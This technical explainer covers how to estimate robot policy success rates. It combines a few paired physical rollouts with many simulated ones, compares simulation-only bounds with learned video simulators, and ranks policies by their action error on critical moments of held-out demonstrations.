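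The first term has expected value $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and the second, the correction, has expected value $\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f]$. They add up to $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is, provided both sets of positions come from the same distribution.

For example, suppose 72% of 1,000 simulated rollouts succeed. On 50 paired starts, the policy succeeds 35 times in simulation and 30 times on the robot. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 62%.

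The two terms use separate rollouts, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}, \qquad \sigma_{Y-f}^2 = \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across starts. More simulation shrinks only the first term. Physical rollouts alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so even unlimited simulation helps only if $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is smaller than $\sigma_Y^2$. This requires $\rho > \sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$, or a correlation above 0.5 if real and simulated outcomes vary equally.

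The table keeps the success counts from the example and changes only how often the simulator and the robot disagree about a start.

| Starts with different outcomes | Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent physical rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.80 | 4.5 points | 120 |
| 13 of 50 | 0.45 | 7.2 points | 46 |
| 23 of 50 | 0.00 | 9.6 points | 26 |
| No simulator | | 6.9 points | 50 |

In the second row, the simulator is right about 37 of 50 starts, and using it still makes the estimate slightly worse.

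Giving the simulated scores a weight below 1 reduces this risk. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the variance is $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2/n$, which is never higher than the variance without the simulator. But the evaluator has to estimate the weight, usually from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a method of this kind on artificial data with a known mean. In some settings, its intervals contained the true mean too rarely, and adding simulated data made them miss it more often.

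### SureSim on a physical arm

Badithela and colleagues propose SureSim, which uses a fixed weight of 1. They tested it on pick-and-place tasks with a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software generated a 3D model of each object from a single photo. The simulation-only rollouts used up to 2,100 other objects from RoboCasa's library. Scores included partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

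The two policies were a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each paired evaluation of the diffusion policy used one object and averaged the real score over five starts, so 60 pairs took 300 physical rollouts. For π0, each pair used one object at one start. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, the researchers used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated rollouts from a 2 cm square around each real start.

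The table shows results for 60 pairs and 90% intervals, averaged over 100 random draws of the data. The last column compares SureSim with the number of physical evaluations needed for an equally narrow interval without simulation.

| Test | Mean real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Physical evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
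| π0, four starts | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starts | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, the interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 points. Judging by the variances alone, the savings in the first two tests would be 48% and 35%. SureSim saves less, probably because its intervals are valid for small samples and any distribution of scores, so they must allow for a wide range of possible corrections. More simulation doesn't close this gap. With π0 and four starts, the interval stopped shrinking by about 500 additional simulations.

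The objects are the weakest part of the design, because the paired and simulation-only objects came from different collections. In the four-start test, π0 scored 82.0% in simulation on the paired objects and 77.2% on the simulation-only ones. The real robot averaged 82.5% on the paired objects, so the correction adds half a point and the estimate is about 78%. If the simulation-only objects are harder, the interval describes neither collection. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes both sets come from the same distribution. Evaluators who vary cup positions or camera angles can meet this assumption more easily, by drawing all conditions from one list and choosing the paired ones at random.

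### Why each slice needs its own correction

In the two π0 tests, most of the simulator's correlation of 0.59 probably came from correctly showing that the fourth start was hard. If the four starts were equally common, the averages imply that the fourth scored about 35% on the robot and 48% in simulation, while the other three averaged 98% and 93%. Among those three easier starts, the simulator did not predict which rollouts would fail.

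Slicing removes differences between groups of conditions, so a correlation measured over all conditions can overstate how much the simulator helps within a slice. Strong policies also have little variance to reduce in clean slices.

The correction can also differ between slices. Suppose the simulator predicts 90% success under clean conditions and 80% with new lamps, while the true rates are 88% and 50%. Applying the clean correction of −2 points to the new lamps gives 78%, which is 28 points too high. Applying the average of the two corrections, −16 points, to both slices gives 74% and 64%. The average of these estimates is correct, but the clean estimate is 14 points too low and the new-lamp estimate is 14 points too high.

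Such a mismatch is plausible because engineers usually tune a simulator to the normal scene. It may render new lamps poorly, or model friction inaccurately when an unfamiliar object needs a firmer grip. Each slice therefore needs its own random sample of paired rollouts, and 60 pairs split equally among three slices leave only 20 for each correction. The evaluator can run a small pilot in each slice to check whether the real-minus-simulated differences vary less than the real scores. If they don't, the evaluator should use only physical rollouts for that slice.

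### Bounds from simulation alone

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, calculate bounds without any physical rollouts. Their basic method assumes that the simulator reproduces reality exactly, so simulated failures can go straight into a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. A more cautious version assumes only that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $\alpha$. If $\bar{q}_{\text{sim}}$ is the upper bound on the simulated failure rate, then with the same confidence

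$$q_{\text{real}} \le \bar{q}_{\text{sim}} + \alpha.$$

With 50 failures in 1,000 simulated rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the simulated failure rate is 6.3%. Allowing for a ten-point gap between the simulated and real rates raises the bound on the real rate to 16.3%. With 100,000 rollouts and the same share of failures, the bound on the real rate would still be 15.1%, because more simulation can't reduce the assumed gap.

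Setting $\alpha$ too low is worse than getting a wide bound. Suppose the policy fails in 5% of simulated rollouts and 8% of real ones, but the evaluator assumes no gap. A nominal 95% bound from 1,000 simulated rollouts would then cover the real failure rate in fewer than 2% of repetitions. More simulated rollouts would reduce that percentage further, because the bound would converge to 5%.

Vincent and colleagues tested the cautious bounds by changing the randomness of a simulated robot's starting state, and the bounds held at the guaranteed rate whenever the change stayed within $\alpha$. They note that choosing $\alpha$ may be difficult. A sliced evaluation requires a separate assumption for every slice, and engineers usually know least about the gap under shifted conditions. Paired rollouts measure the gap, so they don't need this assumption.

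Simulation-only bounds still make sense when a physical test would be dangerous. The evaluator can then report how far the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one without changing the conclusion. If the requirement is a failure rate below 20%, a simulated upper bound of 6.3% satisfies it as long as that difference is less than 13.7 points.

### Learned video simulators

A physics simulator needs 3D models and careful tuning for every new scene. A learned video simulator instead generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy reacts to the generated images, and a person or another model judges whether the robot succeeds in the video.

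Several systems agree closely with physical tests when all conditions are pooled. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena's tests of eight policies in a learned simulator, and its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on the same 90 sessions and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 physical and 50 simulated rollouts per policy and found a correlation of 0.877.

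However, these correlations are calculated across policies, using their average scores, whereas the $\rho$ in the variance formula is calculated across starts for one policy. A simulator could rank policies perfectly without predicting which starts a given policy fails from, and it would then not narrow that policy's interval.

A model that ranks policies well may also fail to narrow the interval for the difference between two policies. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) trained models of two simulated walking and running tasks, with the original simulator standing in for reality. The models ranked 45 policies per task well, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. But their errors for two policies run from the same start were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.01 and 0.09. Matching the starts therefore changed the standard deviation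 of the estimated difference by less than 3%. Ariq and Ahmad suggest that different policies soon follow different paths from the same start, and that the model makes different errors on each path.

A high correlation can also hide a large bias. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared learned simulators with LIBERO's own simulator, using eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT and 300 starts. The scores from PrimeSim's own model were within 7 points of LIBERO's for every policy. The scores from a public video model fine-tuned on LIBERO had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO's, but they were 12 to 18 points too low for the three best policies.

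*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) gives the most useful breakdown by kind of shift. The Google DeepMind team used an image editor to add coloured cloths, small or large soft toys, or new target objects to pictures of familiar scenes, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. Across the whole study, the team ran more than 1,600 physical trials on a two-armed robot.

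For the policy that had done best under familiar conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, coloured cloths more and new target objects the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of shift. With so few points, a 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.1 to 0.99 even if the team counted the familiar condition as a fifth. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones.

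The team also compared five policies within each kind of shift. Predictions tracked the real differences well for backgrounds and added toys. All the policies did badly with new target objects, so there was little difference to predict. The simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during contact, and the rollouts lasted only eight seconds.

*PolaRiS* (2025) reports a more serious version of the contact problem. In its tests in varied scenes, the open-source video model Ctrl-World often invented events when the robot touched an object, which made the rollouts hard to score.

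*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that a learned simulator is reliable only for combinations of images and actions that occurred in its training data. A distribution shift can push a policy into clumsy movements that no demonstrator made, so the simulator may be least accurate where the policy fails. The paper also says the gap between generated video and reality cannot be measured, because an invented future has no real recording to compare it with. This is true of a single video, but paired rollouts can still measure the average difference in success between simulation and reality for a slice.

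### Ranking policies by their errors on demonstrations

Another test takes even less work because it needs no rollouts. It gives the policy images from held-out demonstrations and compares the predicted actions with the demonstrator's. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE) over the whole recording. Much of this error comes from free movements through the air, where many paths work equally well, and little comes from the short moments that determine whether a grasp succeeds.

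In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang and colleagues restrict the calculation to those moments. A vision-language model watches each demonstration and marks the critical intervals, such as grasping, inserting or aligning an object. For each step $t$ in these intervals, the measure compares the predicted actions $\hat{a}$ with the demonstrated actions $a$:

$$\ell_t = \min_{P} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(p,q) \in P} \lVert \hat{a}_{t,p} - a_{t,q} \rVert^2.$$

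The matching $P$ can shift actions slightly in time, so a correct grasp that comes a fraction of a second early is penalized only slightly. The predictions also get the same smoothing the robot would apply during a rollout. The final score is the median of $\ell_t$ over all critical steps.

Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between this score and the success rate was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary MSE. The ideal value is −1, since policies with lower error should have higher success rates.

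Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison under shifted conditions, using demonstrations recorded under the same shift. For new layouts, they used the withheld frame around the training area described earlier. The table shows the rank correlation and, in brackets, the points of success lost by choosing the policy with the lowest error instead of the best policy. The middle measure adjusts the error for movement size.

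| Shift | Ordinary MSE | Adjusted for movement size | Critical Interval MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object layout | −0.77 (0) | −0.86 (0) | −0.88 (0) |
| Background and table texture | −0.68 (12.5) | −0.63 (32.5) | −0.66 (1.4) |
| Skills absent from training | −0.36 (12.0) | −0.67 (0) | −0.69 (12.0) |

Critical Interval MSE ranks policies best under new layouts. Under visual shift, it ranks them no better than ordinary MSE but picks a much better policy. Many policies had success rates near zero under visual and skill shifts, which made them hard to rank.

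The physical tests used only four policies per task, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance about once in 24 attempts. When the robot had to unplug something in new environments, the rank correlation between error and performance was +0.40, so policies with larger errors tended to do better. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the error partly measured differences between their styles.

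Even a perfect ranking wouldn't give a success rate. Three policies that succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of rollouts have the same order as three that succeed in 70%, 80% and 90%. Converting error into a success rate requires fitting the relationship between them on real rollouts, and that relationship may change with new lighting or objects. Like any test on held-out demonstrations, the measure also misses what happens after the policy makes a mistake. It is therefore best used to choose a few checkpoints for physical rollouts.
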